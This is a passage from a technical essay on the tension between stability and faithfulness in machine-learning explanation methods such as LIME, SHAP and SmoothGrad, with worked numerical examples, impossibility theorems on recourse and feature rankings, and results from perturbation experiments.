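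Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, point out that a model's local behaviour may vary abruptly because the task or the model is complex, or because the model lacks robustness. A faithful explanation then has to vary abruptly too.

### Neighbours on different sides of a split

*EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) gives a third example, a hypothetical decision tree that first checks whether an input's second feature is above or below 3. Two inputs differ only in this feature, which is 2.99 in one and 3.01 in the other. They take different branches at the first step, and the rest of the calculation is likely to use quite different features.

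Suppose the lender uses a tree like this whose first split is at three years in the job. Below three years, the lender refuses anyone who owes more than £10,000. At three years or more, it ignores debt and refuses anyone who earns less than £35,000. Two people each earn £30,000 and owe £12,000, but one has been in her job for 2.99 years and the other for 3.01. The lender refuses both, the first because of her debt and the second because of her income. Their explanations should differ, as with the 12-point deduction described earlier.

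*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) uses this kind of case to criticise a common experiment, in which researchers alter an input until the explanation changes but the label doesn't, then blame the explanation method. An unchanged label is weak evidence that the model reasoned in the same way, because a complicated calculation is reduced to one of only a few classes. The lender has only two answers, so many different applications must receive the same one.

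The correct explanation here still depends on the question. Suppose SHAP is run with approval counted as 1, refusal as 0, and a single reference person, the average applicant, who earns £40,000, owes £10,000 and has six years in the job. For the woman with 3.01 years, SHAP attributes the refusal entirely to income. For the woman with 2.99 years, it attributes half to income and half to debt, although the tree never used her income. Income gets a share because SHAP also evaluates imaginary applicants who combine her income with six years in the job, and the lender would refuse them. This answers how she differs from the average applicant, but not which rule the lender applied to her.

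### A smooth model and a random explainer

Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) conclude from their theorems in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* that smooth models lend themselves to stable explanations. But an explainer that samples at random can still produce unstable ones. For example, the slope of f(x) = x² is 2 at x = 1 and changes gradually, reaching 2.02 at x = 1.01. Suppose a simplified version of LIME explains this model at x = 1 by drawing two random points within a distance of 1 from the input and reporting the slope of the line through them. For x², that slope is the sum of their x-values, so draws of 0.3 and 0.9 give an explanation of 1.2, while draws of 1.4 and 1.8 give 3.2.

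Someone who ran this explainer once at x = 1 and once at x = 1.01 might see the explanation jump from 1.2 to 3.2 and conclude that the model has a ripple. They can check this by rerunning the explainer on the same input with a new random seed. The gradient of the rippled function at x = 0 is always 11, but the explanation of x² varies from run to run. If reruns on one input differ as much as the explanations of neighbouring inputs do, random sampling is enough to account for the jump.

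Drawing more points also helps. Fitting the line to 1,000 points instead of two reduces the standard deviation of the slope for x² to about 0.02. For the rippled function, drawing more points from a neighbourhood much narrower than one ripple would only confirm the difference between the slopes of 11 and −9.

The jump depends on using a new seed. If the analyst fixes the seed so that the explainer always uses the points 0.7 and 0.1 below the input, it returns 2x − 0.8, which is 1.2 at x = 1 and 1.22 at x = 1.01. The jump disappears, but the explanation is still 0.8 too low. Bove and colleagues mention that some researchers have replaced the random step in explanation methods with a deterministic one. This guarantees repeatability, but if the chosen points are unrepresentative, the method will repeat the same error.

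Rerunning the explainer therefore shows where the variation comes from but not whether the explanation is right. Researchers can check that by running the explainer on a model whose workings they know. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear model, but their explanations of a non-linear one varied considerably within small neighbourhoods. This comparison doesn't show where the variation came from, because a linear model has no ripples and, like the lender's formula, hides sampling noise. A better test model is curved but simple enough to understand, like x².

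*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) reports a broader comparison of this kind. It tested LIME, SHAP and another attribution method, LPI, on two simple classifiers, logistic regression and naive Bayes. LIME was the least robust method, yet its explanations were the most accurate on two of the measures. Someone choosing a method for its stability would have rejected LIME. Such tests are limited because a method that works on a simple classifier may fail on a large neural network.

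### Whether stability conflicts with faithfulness

Zhou and colleagues conclude from their tree that "robustness generally conflicts with correctness". *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) discusses a similar objection to making explanations less sensitive to the input. If the model is sensitive, its explanation should be too, and reducing the explanation's sensitivity could make it less faithful.

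Other researchers expect stable explanations to be useful. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) calls it desirable for nearby points with similar labels to have similar explanations. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), several interpretations of the same behaviour can coexist without a robustness requirement, and robust interpretations should help uncover the faithful ones.

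Zhou and colleagues themselves give the best argument for stability. People rarely want to understand just one prediction, and instead use a few explanations to judge the whole model, such as whether it relies on a coincidence in the data or discriminates against a group. This is easier when explanations change slowly than when they change erratically, even if the erratic ones are all correct.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how wrong people can be when they generalise from explanations. They used SHAP to explain a language model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In one sentence, "memorable" received an attribution of 0.48 on a scale from −1 to 1. A reader might infer that all words more positive than "memorable" receive at least 0.48, but this was true only 3.1% of the time. To be right about 90% of the time, the reader would have to widen the range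 to −0.01 to 1, which excludes little more than negative values. Common words such as "the" and "of" should hardly matter, but their attributions fell between −0.05 and 0.05 in only 64% of cases.

These figures compare words in different sentences, so they don't measure input stability. They also don't separate the variation due to the language model from the variation due to SHAP. But they support the claim that a few local explanations can give a false impression of a model.

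In two of the four examples, stability does not reduce faithfulness. The gradient of the linear classifier is perfectly stable and perfectly faithful, and the random explanation of x² becomes more stable and more accurate as the explainer draws more points. It is therefore too strong to say that stability "generally" reduces faithfulness. In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) treat the loss as dependent on the model, and prove that a robust model gives robust explanations without that loss.

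For the rippled function, the answer depends on what the explanation should be faithful to. Yeh and colleagues measure unfaithfulness, which they call infidelity, by changing the input and comparing the real change in the output with the change that the explanation implies. With one input, they calculate the average of

(step × explanation − real change)²

over the steps that interest the user. Start at x = 0 and compare two explanations, the gradient of 11 and the overall trend of 1.

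| Step in x | Real change in output | Change implied by 11 | Change implied by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

The gradient is right for tiny steps and badly wrong for larger ones, and the opposite is true of the trend. Someone who averages the gradient over a neighbourhood moves from one to the other. SmoothGrad does this by adding random noise to the input many times and averaging the resulting gradients. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average for the rippled function is

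1 + 10 cos(1000x) × exp(−(1000σ)²/2)

With σ = 0.001, the smoothed explanation still swings between about −5 and 7. With σ = 0.003, it stays between 0.89 and 1.11, but this stable explanation no longer gives the slope at x. Bove and colleagues note that a user unaware of this trade-off may see the instability of a very local explanation as a defect, although more local explanations are generally expected to be less stable.

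In experiments by Yeh and colleagues, smoothing often improved both stability and faithfulness. For the gradient on images of handwritten digits, SmoothGrad reduced sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On small colour photographs, infidelity fell from 15.99 to 13.94 while sensitivity stayed at 1.15. Their theory suggests that averaging helps because the errors of neighbouring explanations can have opposite signs and cancel. In the rippled function, 11 is 10 above the trend and −9 is 10 below it. But Yeh and colleagues chose to measure infidelity with large changes to the input, which should favour explanations that capture the trend.

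Subhash and colleagues, however, cite evidence that smoothing gradient attributions makes them less faithful. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) reports that a smoothing method called MeTFA slightly lowered the faithfulness of some explanations on traditional measures but raised it considerably on new measures designed to be robust. Different ideas of faithfulness could explain at least part of this disagreement.

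Which idea to use depends on the purpose. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that a measure of faithfulness must be justified by what the explanation is about, what rules require it to disclose, and what purpose the disclosure serves. An auditor who wants to know exactly how the model behaves at one point needs the 11, and someone who asks what would happen if x were much larger needs the 1. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) cites user studies in which people did better with faithful explanations when they audited a model for compliance, and better with robust ones when they reasoned about what-if questions.

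A scientist might also ignore the ripple in order to understand the phenomenon the model represents. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that an approximate explanation of a model can help with this if researchers test the explanation against evidence. If the ripple is an accident of training, the trend of 1 describes the phenomenon better, and this is the situation in which Hancox-Li wants robustness. But the trend's stability can't show that the ripple is an accident, because smoothing would remove a real oscillation just as easily.

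The tree is a harder case. Averaging across the split would attribute both women's refusals partly to debt and partly to income, which misstates the rule that applied to each. But the faithful explanation may not help the first woman much. She is 0.01 years, or less than four days, short of three years in the job. If she takes a week to pay off £2,000 of her debt, she will have crossed the split, and the lender will refuse her because of her income.

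The best solution is to tell both women that the prediction depends on debt for people with less than three years in the job, and on income for everyone else. This explanation is faithful to the tree and identical for both of them. It achieves stability by explaining more of the model rather than blurring the explanation of one prediction. Zhou and colleagues mention a method, anchors, that explicitly states where each explanation applies. This solution is harder to apply to a network with thousands of such boundaries, because a full list would be as hard to understand as the network.

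### Schuster and Boge's criteria

Schuster and Boge propose two criteria that try to secure stability without rewarding explanations that never change. Explanation method robustness applies to one method at a time. A case is an input together with the model's output for it, and the criterion has two halves:

- If two cases are closer together than a chosen distance, the method's explanations of them must also be closer together than a chosen tolerance.
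- If two cases are further apart than a chosen distance, the explanations must differ by more than a chosen tolerance.

Different cases sometimes deserve the same explanation, so Schuster and Boge allow a weaker requirement for distant cases: the probability that two of them receive nearly the same explanation must stay below a chosen limit. They apply the same conditions to whole models. A method should give similar explanations for two similarly trained image networks, and presumably different ones for networks with different architectures.

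Explanatory robustness compares several methods. Their explanations of one case must differ by less than a tolerance after being converted to a comparable form, for instance by turning Shapley values into a heatmap. If two cases are far apart, one method's explanation of the first must differ from another method's explanation of the second. The methods must also have the same goal, so comparing a global SHAP explanation with a local LIME explanation would make no sense. Each method must pass the first criterion by itself before its agreement with others counts.

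Explanations must also be distinct because stability alone is too easy to achieve. Yeh and colleagues point out that the least sensitive explanation possible is a constant one, like that of the program that prints "income" for every applicant. Its explanations are perfectly stable, and two such programs always agree with each other. Schuster and Boge call agreement spurious when methods agree in cases where they should not. Freiesleben and Grote make the related point that saliency maps' robustness to changes in the model counts against them.

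Security is another reason for explanations to change when predictions do. Attackers can sometimes completely alter a prediction by changing an image in a way nobody can see. An explanation method that gives the same reasons before and after the change hides the model's weakness. Schuster and Boge therefore count the output as part of the case, so two nearly identical images can be distinct cases if their outputs differ. A method that changes its explanations after every trivial alteration would instead exaggerate the model's sensitivity.

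The table applies the strict version of the method criterion, with ordinary tolerances, to the examples. It includes the explainer for x² both with random points and with fixed ones.

| Model and explanation | Correct? | Similar for similar cases? | Distinct for distinct cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, gradient | Yes | Yes | No: always (2, −1) |
| Rippled function, gradient | Yes, as a slope | No: 11 and −9 | Not always: distant points can share a slope |
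| Decision tree, rule that applied | Yes | No: debt and income | Not always: very different applicants can share a reason |
| x², two random points | No, except by luck | No: 1.2 and 3.2 | Not reliably |
| x², two fixed points | No: 0.8 too low | Yes | Yes |

The only explanation that passes both halves, 2x − 0.8, is wrong for every input. It passes because it changes with x in the same way as the true slope, 2x. A second method that used the same two points would agree with it, so comparing methods would not expose the error. Schuster and Boge concede that this can happen, and add that the studies they cite show only that failing the criteria damages trustworthiness. They leave the question of how strongly passing is associated with correct explanations to experiments in which researchers know the right answer.

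The criteria correctly rule out the random explainer, but they also wrongly rule out the linear classifier's gradient as an explanation. That gradient is the same for every input because the model treats every input the same way. The weaker version doesn't help, since the probability that two distant cases receive the same explanation is 100%. Schuster and Boge would let an analyst specify regions in which distant cases should receive the same explanation, but here the region would have to include every possible input.

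The rippled function and the tree can pass the first half if the analyst adjusts the settings. The gradient of the rippled function changes by no more than 1 over a distance of 0.0001, so it passes if points count as similar only when they are that close. For the tree, the analyst could treat applicants on opposite sides of the split as different cases, because Schuster and Boge allow measures of distance that reflect meaning as well as numerical closeness. But to make these adjustments, the analyst must already know about the ripple or the split, and people usually ask for an explanation because they don't know such things.

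Comparing methods raises a similar difficulty. At x = 0, the gradient of the rippled function is 11, but a line LIME fits to a wide neighbourhood has a slope of about 1. Both explain an individual prediction, one of the goals Schuster and Boge give as examples. But the gradient describes much smaller changes in x than the LIME slope does, so their disagreement is no reason to distrust either. SmoothGrad with enough noise would agree with the wide LIME fit, but both would be wrong about the slope at 0.

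Schuster and Boge defend their criteria partly by arguing that researchers usually have no correct explanation to compare with, so consistency is generally the only available way to increase trustworthiness. But the examples suggest other ways. An analyst can query the model after a small step to check a claimed slope, rerun the explainer with a new seed, or try it on a curved model with a known answer. Bove and colleagues recommend that developers assess faithfulness before any other property of an explanation. If an explanation fails a stability criterion, that is a reason to make these checks before deciding whether the explanation or the model is responsible.

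## Theorems on what a stable explanation can also do

A theorem can cover a whole class of models, including ones nobody has trained yet, whereas querying a model or rerunning an explainer tells an analyst only about that model. Some theorems guarantee stable explanations if the model is smooth enough, or if the explanation method averages over a wide enough neighbourhood. Others show that a stable explanation can't always do something else people want, such as show an applicant how to get a better decision.

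### SHAP on a smooth model

Khan and colleagues proved that SHAP explanations of a smooth model have input stability. Take two inputs at random from the data and suppose they are no further apart than a chosen radius. The model counts as smooth, with Lipschitz constant L, if with probability at least 1 − α

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′)

For a model with n features, the SHAP explanations of the two inputs then satisfy, with probability at least 1 − β,

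d(φ(x), φ(x′)) ≤ 2 × n^(1/p) × L × d(x, x′)

The number p determines how distance is measured, and p = 2 gives straight-line distance. With 16 features, p = 2 and L = 1, the explanation's constant is at most 2 × 4 × 1 = 8. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their predictions differ by at most 0.1 and their explanations by at most 0.8.

A feature's SHAP value is a weighted average of differences between the model's output with the feature and its output without it. Between two inputs at distance D, each of those outputs changes by at most L × D, so each difference changes by at most 2 × L × D. The weights add up to 1, so the average also changes by at most 2 × L × D. If all 16 SHAP values change by this maximum, the straight-line distance between the two lists of values is √16 = 4 times the maximum.

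This explains why SHAP would be stable on the rippled function x + 0.01 sin(1000x), whose gradient jumps from 11 to −9 as x goes from 0 to π/1000. With a single input, the SHAP value is the prediction minus the average prediction, so over that interval it rises by the same amount as the prediction, about 0.003. A small L limits how fast the output changes, but the output's slope can still change abruptly, so the theorem has no counterpart for the plain gradient.

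The bound can be far above the actual constant. The lender's formula has L = √(2² + 3² + 4²) = 5.4 and three features, so the bound is 18.7, while the actual constant is 4, the largest weight. Khan and colleagues also found in experiments that SHAP was more stable than their theorem guarantees. However, they counted two inputs as neighbours if they were closer than the median distance between training points, which includes about half of all pairs.

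The step from α to β is weaker. SHAP also needs the model's output when some features are missing, and Khan and colleagues fill the gaps with zeros. A model could be smooth for every real applicant but erratic for an imaginary one with no income and no debt. They argue that β is close to α when such artificial inputs are very rare in the data. That looks doubtful, because if the data contain hardly any of these inputs, the assumption hardly restricts how the model treats them, yet SHAP uses them for every explanation. If L holds for all inputs, including artificial ones, the theorem is safe and the bound is certain.

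Some methods can give unstable explanations however smooth the model is. For tabular data, LIME can optionally sort each feature into bins, such as incomes from £25,000 to £30,000. Khan and colleagues point out that two people in the same bins then receive identical explanations, while two almost identical people on either side of a bin's edge may receive completely different ones.

### Smoothing the explanation instead

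If the model isn't smooth, an analyst can still smooth the explanation with SmoothGrad, where σ is again the standard deviation of the noise. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* compares SmoothGrad with C-LIME, a version of LIME that draws normally distributed points with the same σ and weights them equally. As the number of points grows, both methods arrive at the same explanation. For a model with one input, that explanation is the covariance between the points and their scores, divided by σ². For x², both methods return 2x. Their agreement is therefore guaranteed with enough points, so it isn't the kind of evidence Hancox-Li wants, which has to come from independent methods.

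The paper's theorem on input stability is that if the gradient is never longer than G, the explanation's Lipschitz constant is at most

G / (2σ)

Doubling σ halves the limit, which doesn't depend on the number of features. But the published limit is too low by up to a factor of two. The rippled function is a counterexample. Its gradient is never larger than 11, so with σ = 0.001 the published limit is 5,500. The smoothed explanation is 1 + 10 cos(1000x) × 0.607, which changes at a rate of up to 10 × 1000 × 0.607, or about 6,070. The error comes from a step in the proof that mixes two conventions for measuring the distance between probability distributions. Correcting it gives a limit of G/σ, which is 11,000 here, and more smoothing still guarantees more stability.

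Smoothing makes an explanation less faithful wherever the model's slope really changes. Suppose the lender gives 4 points for each year in the job up to three years and none for later years. The correct slope is 4 at 2.5 years and 0 at 3.5 years.

| σ, in years | Limit on the constant, G/σ | Explanation at 2.5 years | Explanation at 3.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
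| 1 | 4 | 2.8 | 1.2 |

With σ = 1, the two explanations differ by about 1.5 points instead of 4. But someone with 3.5 years in the job would read that another year adds 1.2 points, when it adds none.

These guarantees apply to the average over infinitely many points, so a real run needs enough points for its results to be repeatable. Halving SmoothGrad's sampling error takes about four times as many points. In the paper's experiments, 100 points were enough to bring the two methods' results close together on all three datasets, which is far fewer points than the theory required.

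The theorem assumes that the model has a bounded gradient. A decision tree doesn't satisfy this assumption, because its output is flat except at the splits, where it jumps. Near a split, SmoothGrad would average zeros and return zero, while C-LIME would find a slope, so the two methods would no longer agree either.

### Why advice on recourse sometimes has to jump

In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) ask whether a stable attribution can also tell people how to get a better decision. One of their examples is a website that checks profile pictures. It subtracts the average brightness of the background from that of the person, squares the difference, and accepts the picture if the result is large enough.

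Let x be the difference in brightness, so the score is f(x) = x². Suppose the website requires a score of 1 and the user can change x by at most 1 in either direction.

- At x = 0.1, making the person lighter can bring x to 1.1 and the score to 1.21, which is enough. Making the person darker can only bring x to −0.9 and the score to 0.81.
- At x = −0.1, the opposite is true, and only making the person darker works.
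- At x = 0, both work, because x = 1 and x = −1 each give a score of exactly 1.

An attribution that points users toward recourse must be positive just to the right of 0 and negative just to the left, so if it is continuous, it must be 0 at x = 0. But a user at x = 0 also has recourse, and an attribution of 0 doesn't point to it. So no continuous attribution for this model can point every user who has recourse toward it.

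The example satisfies the paper's definitions. Fokkema and colleagues call an attribution φ recourse sensitive if, whenever the person can reach some input y that gives a good enough result,

φ(x) = α(y − x)  for one such y and some α > 0

If several directions work, the attribution may point in any of them. If none works, it may be anything. By "robust" they mean that φ is continuous, which is a form of input stability. Their own x² example has a slightly different goal, which is to raise the score by a fixed amount instead of reaching a fixed score. If that amount is 1, the result near 0 is the same. From 0.1, a full step to the right raises the score by 1.2, but a full step to the left raises it by only 0.8.

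The theorem generalises this to any limit on how far people can move and any goal that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the move. In each case, there is a continuous model for which no attribution is both recourse sensitive and continuous. The theorem requires that some improvement in the output would meet the goal, that staying in place would not, and that the set of possible inputs contains a line segment longer than the permitted move.

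Fokkema and colleagues prove this with a function shaped like a valley with a flat floor. If the permitted move is 1, the output is low between −0.75 and 0.75, rises steeply, and is high beyond −0.875 and 0.875. A person at 0.5 can reach a high output only by moving right, so the attribution there must be positive. A person at −0.5 can reach one only by moving left, so the attribution there must be negative. A continuous attribution must therefore be 0 somewhere between them. But everyone between them can reach a high output in at least one direction, so the attribution can't be 0 for any of them. With more features, the same proof works if the output follows this shape along one feature and doesn't depend on the others.

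How serious the jump is depends on how one measures the distance between explanations. The definition allows attributions of any length, so for the profile pictures one could choose φ(x) = 0.001x everywhere except at 0, and φ(0) = 0.001. This attribution points in a correct direction for every rejected picture, and its only jump is 0.001. If the distance counts only size, the attribution is robust in Freiesleben and Grote's terms for small changes in x, with any tolerance above 0.001. If the distance counts direction, the explanation reverses at 0. A counterfactual explanation can't be scaled down in this way, because it states the whole move. At x = 0.01 the nearest accepted picture is 0.99 to the right, and at x = −0.01 it is 0.99 to the left.

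Methods also fail to different degrees. SmoothGrad returns 2x for this model, which is continuous and points the right way for every rejected picture except the one at exactly 0. Nobody designed SHAP to show which way to move, and it does much worse if someone reads it as a direction. With one feature, SHAP is x² minus the average score, which is the same for x and −x, so it can't point right for one and left for the other. Between −1 and 1 the model's Lipschitz constant is 2, and Khan and colleagues' theorem guarantees that SHAP's Lipschitz constant is at most 4. SHAP is therefore stable here but misleads half the users who read it as a direction.

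Fokkema and colleagues also tried explanation methods on 53 greyscale pictures they made from a user icon. For one rejected picture with almost no contrast, LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods all gave every pixel the same value. Lightening or darkening every pixel equally leaves the contrast unchanged, so none of these explanations would have helped the user.

### Restrictions that remove the conflict

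Fokkema and colleagues prove that the conflict disappears for an accept-or-reject model whose accepted inputs form a convex set, which means that a straight line between any two accepted inputs contains only accepted inputs. Each rejected person then has a single nearest accepted input, which moves gradually as the person's input changes. The lender's formula satisfies this condition. If the distance treats £1,000 and one year as equal steps, the applicant would reach the nearest approval with £1,240 more income, £1,860 less debt and 2.5 more years in the job. Had she earned £200 more, the figures would have been £1,210, £1,820 and 2.4 years. The profile pictures don't satisfy the condition, because the accepted values lie on both sides of the rejected ones.

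Fokkema and colleagues show that, if people can change only one feature at a time, a continuous attribution can be recourse sensitive exactly when everyone who has recourse can be assigned a direction that works for them, with no two groups with different directions touching. If users could change the brightness difference by only 0.9 instead of 1, those between −0.1 and 0.1 would have no recourse. The attribution could then pass through 0 among them, so φ(x) = x, for example, would be both continuous and recourse sensitive. This stability is possible because no explanation can help those users, so a stable explanation isn't always a sign that users are better off.

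Fokkema and colleagues suggest another possibility, which is to change the explanation's form so that it lists every direction that works. If users could change the difference by up to 1.2, everyone between −0.2 and 0.2 would receive both options, and any two users less than 0.4 apart would have at least one option in common. With a limit of exactly 1, this fails because users just to the left and right of 0 still have no option in common.

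They also suggest explaining the model in terms of more abstract features. The advice "increase the contrast", for example, is the same for everyone whose picture the website rejects, but users must work out whether to lighten or darken the person.

When none of this is possible, Fokkema and colleagues would give up stability, because the purpose of such explanations is to provide recourse. That seems right, because a person at x = −0.1 needs to know that darkening the picture works, even if a near neighbour needs the opposite advice. Their theorem assumes a fixed model, but recourse can also fail because the lender retrains the model before the applicant has made the change.

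### One ranking for many models

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, claim a similar conflict for model agreement. They consider rankings of features by importance, and they want a ranking to be:

- faithful to a model, which means that it places one feature above another whenever the model's attribution for the first is larger;
- stable, which means that it is the same for every model, for instance after retraining with a new random seed;
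- complete, which means that it puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

They prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if, for some pair of features, one model gives the first the larger attribution and another model gives it to the second. For the refused applicant, the SHAP numbers under the lender's first formula are −20 for income and −16 for years in the job, and under the second they are −15 and −20. A complete ranking must put one of these features first. If it is also stable, it puts the same one first for both formulas, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

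The theorem is correct if a ranking can't place two features above each other, but it doesn't need completeness. Faithfulness to the first formula already requires ranking income above years, and faithfulness to the second requires the reverse, so a tie is faithful to neither. There is a real choice between three properties only if faithfulness is weakened to mean never contradicting the model's order. A tie is then faithful to both formulas, and only a complete ranking has to contradict one of them. Caraker and colleagues in effect switch to this weaker definition when they evaluate their remedy, because their measure of unfaithfulness doesn't count ties as errors.

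The title refers to correlated features, but correlation isn't part of the proof. It helps explain why models that disagree can predict equally well. Take two features a and b, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and compare the models 2a and 2b. They rank the features in opposite orders. If the correlation between a and b is ρ, the typical difference between the two models' predictions is

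2 × √(2(1 − ρ))

With ρ = 0 this is 2.8, more than the predictions' standard deviation of 2, so a lender can usually tell from data on outcomes which model is better. With ρ = 0.99 it is 0.28, and the lender may have no way to tell.

Caraker and colleagues use symmetry to argue more generally that opposite rankings must exist. If swapping two features leaves the population unchanged, then swapping them inside a model produces an equally accurate model that ranks them in the opposite order. Two independent features with equal effects would also meet this condition. Two correlated features with very different effects might not, in which case every good model could rank them the same way. When features are interchangeable, any fixed order contradicts half the models, which is why Caraker and colleagues compare ranking them to flipping a coin.

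They also estimate how unequal the attributions become. For gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, their idealised theory predicts that one of two features with correlation ρ receives 1/(1 − ρ²) times the attribution of the other. With ρ = 0.9, this ratio is 5.3. In their simulations it was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth, and they describe such formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions.

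Their remedy, DASH, trains many models with different random seeds, averages the size of each feature's SHAP values across them, and reports a tie where the difference is too small to trust. In simulated data, the order of two features with a correlation of 0.9 flipped between single models 18.7% of the time. Averaging over 25 models reduced this to 3.7%. Averaging can't stabilize the order of perfectly interchangeable features, because chance alone would decide which average is higher, and two independent averages would disagree half the time however many models they included. So something in the simulation must have distinguished the two features. If it was an accident of the particular dataset, a new dataset could reverse a ranking that looks stable across seeds.

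Averaging also changes what is explained from one model to a collection of models. The average size of the applicant's SHAP numbers under the two formulas is 17.5 for income and 18 for years in the job. If the lender had used the first formula to refuse her, the average would give her short time in the job as the main reason, although the main reason under that formula was income. Caraker and colleagues accept that DASH explains what a class of models learns, and they recommend reporting a single model's own SHAP values, with a warning, to people who need to understand that model.

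*The Attribution Impossibility* is a preprint by three independent researchers, dated 22 May 2026, and its title page lists no journal or conference. The researchers checked their theorems with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof. This is good evidence that the conclusions follow from the definitions and assumptions, but it doesn't show whether a definition of faithfulness is the right one.

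### How often the demands conflict

An impossibility proof can save people from looking for a method that doesn't exist. No attribution method is both continuous and recourse sensitive for every continuous model, so a company that advertises one is mistaken or is using different definitions. But one counterexample is enough to prove such a theorem, so the proof doesn't establish how many people the conflict between the two properties affects.

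In the profile picture example, the share of users with a neighbour who needs the opposite advice depends on how the users are distributed. Two users count as neighbours here if they are less than 0.01 apart. If the rejected pictures are spread evenly between −1 and 1, only about 1% of users are close enough to 0 to have such a neighbour. If most rejected pictures have almost no contrast, most users could be that close. The theorem holds in both cases.

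Fokkema and colleagues expect the conflict in most non-trivial models, including neural networks, decision trees and linear models with an added squared feature, because it arises whenever two regions with recourse in different directions partly overlap. They also warn against dismissing exact ties as rare. In simple classification the ties take up no volume, like the single point 0 on a line, but the advice given to people near a tie can still change sharply. These are good reasons to look for the conflict in real models, but they don't establish how often it occurs.

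Caraker and colleagues report unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public datasets. They got this figure by training models and comparing them, and it would differ for other datasets or another threshold for instability. Finding out how often a particular lender's explanations change requires measuring them on that lender's models and applicants.

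## Experiments that change the input slightly

To measure input stability, researchers keep the model and the explanation method fixed, change an input slightly, and compare the explanations before and after. Most also require the prediction to stay the same, because a new prediction can justify a new explanation. Their results depend heavily on which altered inputs they try and how they measure the change in the explanation.

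*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* proposes a measure that later researchers have reused, the local Lipschitz estimate. If φ(x) is the list of attributions for the input x, the estimate is

L(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where the maximum covers all inputs x′ within a chosen radius of x, and the double bars stand for straight-line distance. Suppose that an input has the attributions (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and that another input 0.1 away has (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). The attributions differ by 0.4, −0.4 and 0, so the distance between them is √(0.16 + 0.16) = 0.57, and the ratio is 5.7. If no other input within the radius gives a larger ratio, 5.7 is the estimate.

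The estimate describes one input and its neighbours, whereas the ordinary Lipschitz constant covers all pairs of inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola preferred the local version because there is no reason to expect similar explanations for very different inputs. They set the radius to 0.1. Nobody can try every input within that radius, so they used a search algorithm that chooses each new trial based on earlier results. It made 200 trials per input, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. The largest ratio it finds is a lower bound on the true maximum.

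### Results from 2017 and 2018

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested seven attribution methods in 2018. To test LIME and SHAP, they trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on several standard datasets and calculated the estimate for 100 or 200 test cases (the paper gives both numbers). They also explained the predictions of a logistic regression trained on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. The COMPAS features are categories, which can't change by a tiny amount, so they compared real defendants with one another, using about 600 test records.

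They published the estimates for LIME and SHAP only as plots. They concluded that most methods were not robust, and that methods such as LIME, which query the model on altered inputs, were less stable than gradient-based methods. The contrast between linear and non-linear models described earlier comes from a synthetic dataset with two features. The non-linear model was a small neural network, and LIME and SHAP often contradicted each other on it.

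In their image experiments, they added random noise to a handwritten digit. The network's confidence barely changed, but the explanations changed considerably, and LIME's changed dramatically. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, they found an alteration almost invisible to people that lowered the network's confidence only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet the saliency maps for the two images looked remarkably different. LIME was the most sensitive method on the digits even though the search for a bad case was limited to 40 trials for LIME, so the comparison probably understates how much more sensitive it is than the other methods.

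The results for random forests are harder to interpret. A forest's output jumps at each split, and the explanation can jump with it. If the explanation changes by 0.2 at a split, two inputs on either side of it give a ratio of 2 when they are 0.1 apart and 200 when they are 0.001 apart. The ratio has no maximum, so the estimate partly measures how close to a split the search got. LIME's random sampling has a similar effect. If two runs on the same input typically differ by 0.05, two inputs 0.001 apart give a ratio of about 50 from the sampling alone.

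Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think the acceptable value depends on what the explanation is for, so they don't name one. They describe an image model that relies partly on background noise, more for some images than for others. A developer tracing an error needs an explanation that includes the noisy pixels, although this makes it less stable. Someone who wants to understand the objects in the images needs an explanation that leaves out the noisy pixels, and it may have to be more stable than the model.

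Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for the worst case. They call an explanation fragile if another image looks the same to a person and receives the same label but has a substantially different explanation. They tested gradient saliency and two methods that compare the image with a reference image. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a straight path from the reference to the image, and DeepLIFT traces the difference between the network's outputs for the two images back through the network. The test images were 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, and further images from CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs. All three methods could give very different explanations while the label stayed the same. In the paper's examples, the highlighted area moves from the object to parts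 of the picture that a person would consider irrelevant.

Ghorbani and colleagues compared rankings of the pixels by importance instead of using the Lipschitz ratio. One of their measures is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. The other is the share of the most important pixels, such as the top 1,000, that stay in that group. In the example with three features, the first two swap places, so the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/(3 × 8) = 0.5. The share that stays is 0 if only the top feature is counted and 1 if the top two are.

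They also tested influence functions, which explain a prediction by identifying the training examples that affected it most. These explanations were similarly fragile for a network that told roses from sunflowers with 97.5% accuracy, so the problem extends beyond feature attributions.

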